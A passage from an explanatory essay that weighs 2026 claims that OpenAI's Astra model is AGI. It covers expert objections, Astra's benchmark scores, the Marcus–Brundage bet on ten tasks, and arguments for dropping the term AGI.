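Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, wrote on 7 September that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. Kanchwala, in *'AGI Has Arrived'*, reports that Huang cited rapid progress and the Nvidia hardware that OpenAI used to train the model, neither of which is evidence of what the model can do. It was Huang's second such announcement of 2026, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, he pointed to the popularity of AI agents. Nvidia profits from enthusiasm about AI, which doesn't make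 the claim false but is a reason to ask for evidence.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he was confident people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that Astra can't. For Walsh, AGI means matching all human cognitive abilities, so one such failure would refute Brockman's claim. Chen and colleagues don't require mastery of everything, so they could accept the same failure and keep their conclusion. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects to the question itself because she thinks no definition is stable enough to test the claim.

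### What Astra's test results show

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) appeared a week after Astra's release. It notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so it compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed, which measure very different things. The Lovelace test requires a system to create something its designers can't explain from its design. Nilsson's employment test requires a system to do jobs that people are paid to do, and the coffee test requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. For Turing's game and the Lovelace test, the AGI Society could list only evidence from earlier GPT models.

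OpenAI's own figures for Astra vary widely:

| Test | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (working at a command line) | 57.9 |
| AutomationBench | 41.4 |

At a pass mark of 50, Astra passes four of these five tests. At 60 it passes two, and at 80 only one. It also failed more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of the ability that Brockman emphasised. But the scores don't form a profile like those of Hendrycks and colleagues, because the tests differ in difficulty and the list gives no human scores. A score of 41.4% might be poor, or better than most people could manage. The results do show that a near-perfect score in mathematics doesn't guarantee near-perfect scores on other tests.

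The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different models. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. An unreleased model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then translated it into a form that a computer could check and verified it. The discovery is therefore evidence of what OpenAI's models can do, but only the translation and checking are evidence of what Astra can do.

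### A bet on ten tasks

Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a test he had already agreed to. In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, announced a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage bet $20,000 that it could, against Marcus's $2,000, with the money going to charity. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

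| Who could do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including when to laugh; understand a new novel beyond its literal text; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventions; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
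| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

Ten separate systems can't share the work, but developers may adapt a system to each task with modest resources, for instance $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's time. A panel of judges decides the bet, and can also consider how general the successful systems are. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

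The test requires a very high level of ability as well as a wide range. A system that did everything in the first two rows would have six successes and still need two from the last row. Translating proofs could be one of them, but the other would have to be writing a prize-worthy book or screenplay, or making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Hardly anyone could pass. Chen and colleagues put revolutionary discoveries in their superhuman tier and don't require them, so a system could be generally intelligent by their standard and still fail this test.

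Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are encouraging but inconclusive for the video-game task, because the benchmark's games are much simpler than most commercial ones. The same is true of its work on the Navier–Stokes proof for the translation task, because the bet requires a system to translate 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

### Does it matter how a system learned?

Bach objects to how models learn, because they have to read the whole internet first. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person, have read far less, and still learn and reason better. People would fail that test too. Goertzel, who instead faulted Astra's creativity, calls the human level "an arbitrary point" on the scale of intelligence.

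Chen and colleagues reject learning speed as a requirement. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess skill, but Chollet's definition concerns how quickly a system can learn the next game, and the two masters may differ greatly in that.

A contributor to Leiter Reports would compare a machine only with a person who uses the same amount of energy and space. Otherwise, the contributor says, it is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. This standard measures efficiency, whereas a user who needs a contract translated mainly cares whether the translation is right. Engineers could measure Astra's energy use, but the result would not settle whether "general" should include efficiency.

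### Should people stop using the term?

Information Age reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". Some of the company's critics agree, but for different reasons.

In 2025 Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues urged researchers to stop treating AGI as the main goal of their field. They argue that the term creates an illusion of agreement and lets people postpone deciding what a system is for. They want research goals to be more specific and varied, and more people to be involved in choosing them. A hospital could then ask for a system that summarises patients' records with fewer errors than its staff make, and doctors could check whether a system does this. But someone who wants to know how broad a system is would still need a way to compare breadth across tasks, even if they stopped using the term AGI.

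Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the term "AGI" doesn't refer to any particular technology and mainly serves the people promoting it. They say it makes word-predicting programs sound capable of solving homelessness or climate change, and helps companies attract money and avoid regulation. Their argument about promotion doesn't depend on Bender's view that language models are "stochastic parrots", because a company could also exaggerate what a very capable system will do for society.

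Their charge of vagueness fits Brockman's "spiritual concept" better than Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, which are specific enough for people to test and dispute. Dropping the term also might not stop the promotion. When the investor Masayoshi Son helped launch the Stargate data-centre project in January 2025, he said AGI was coming very soon but was "not the goal", and that artificial superintelligence would follow.
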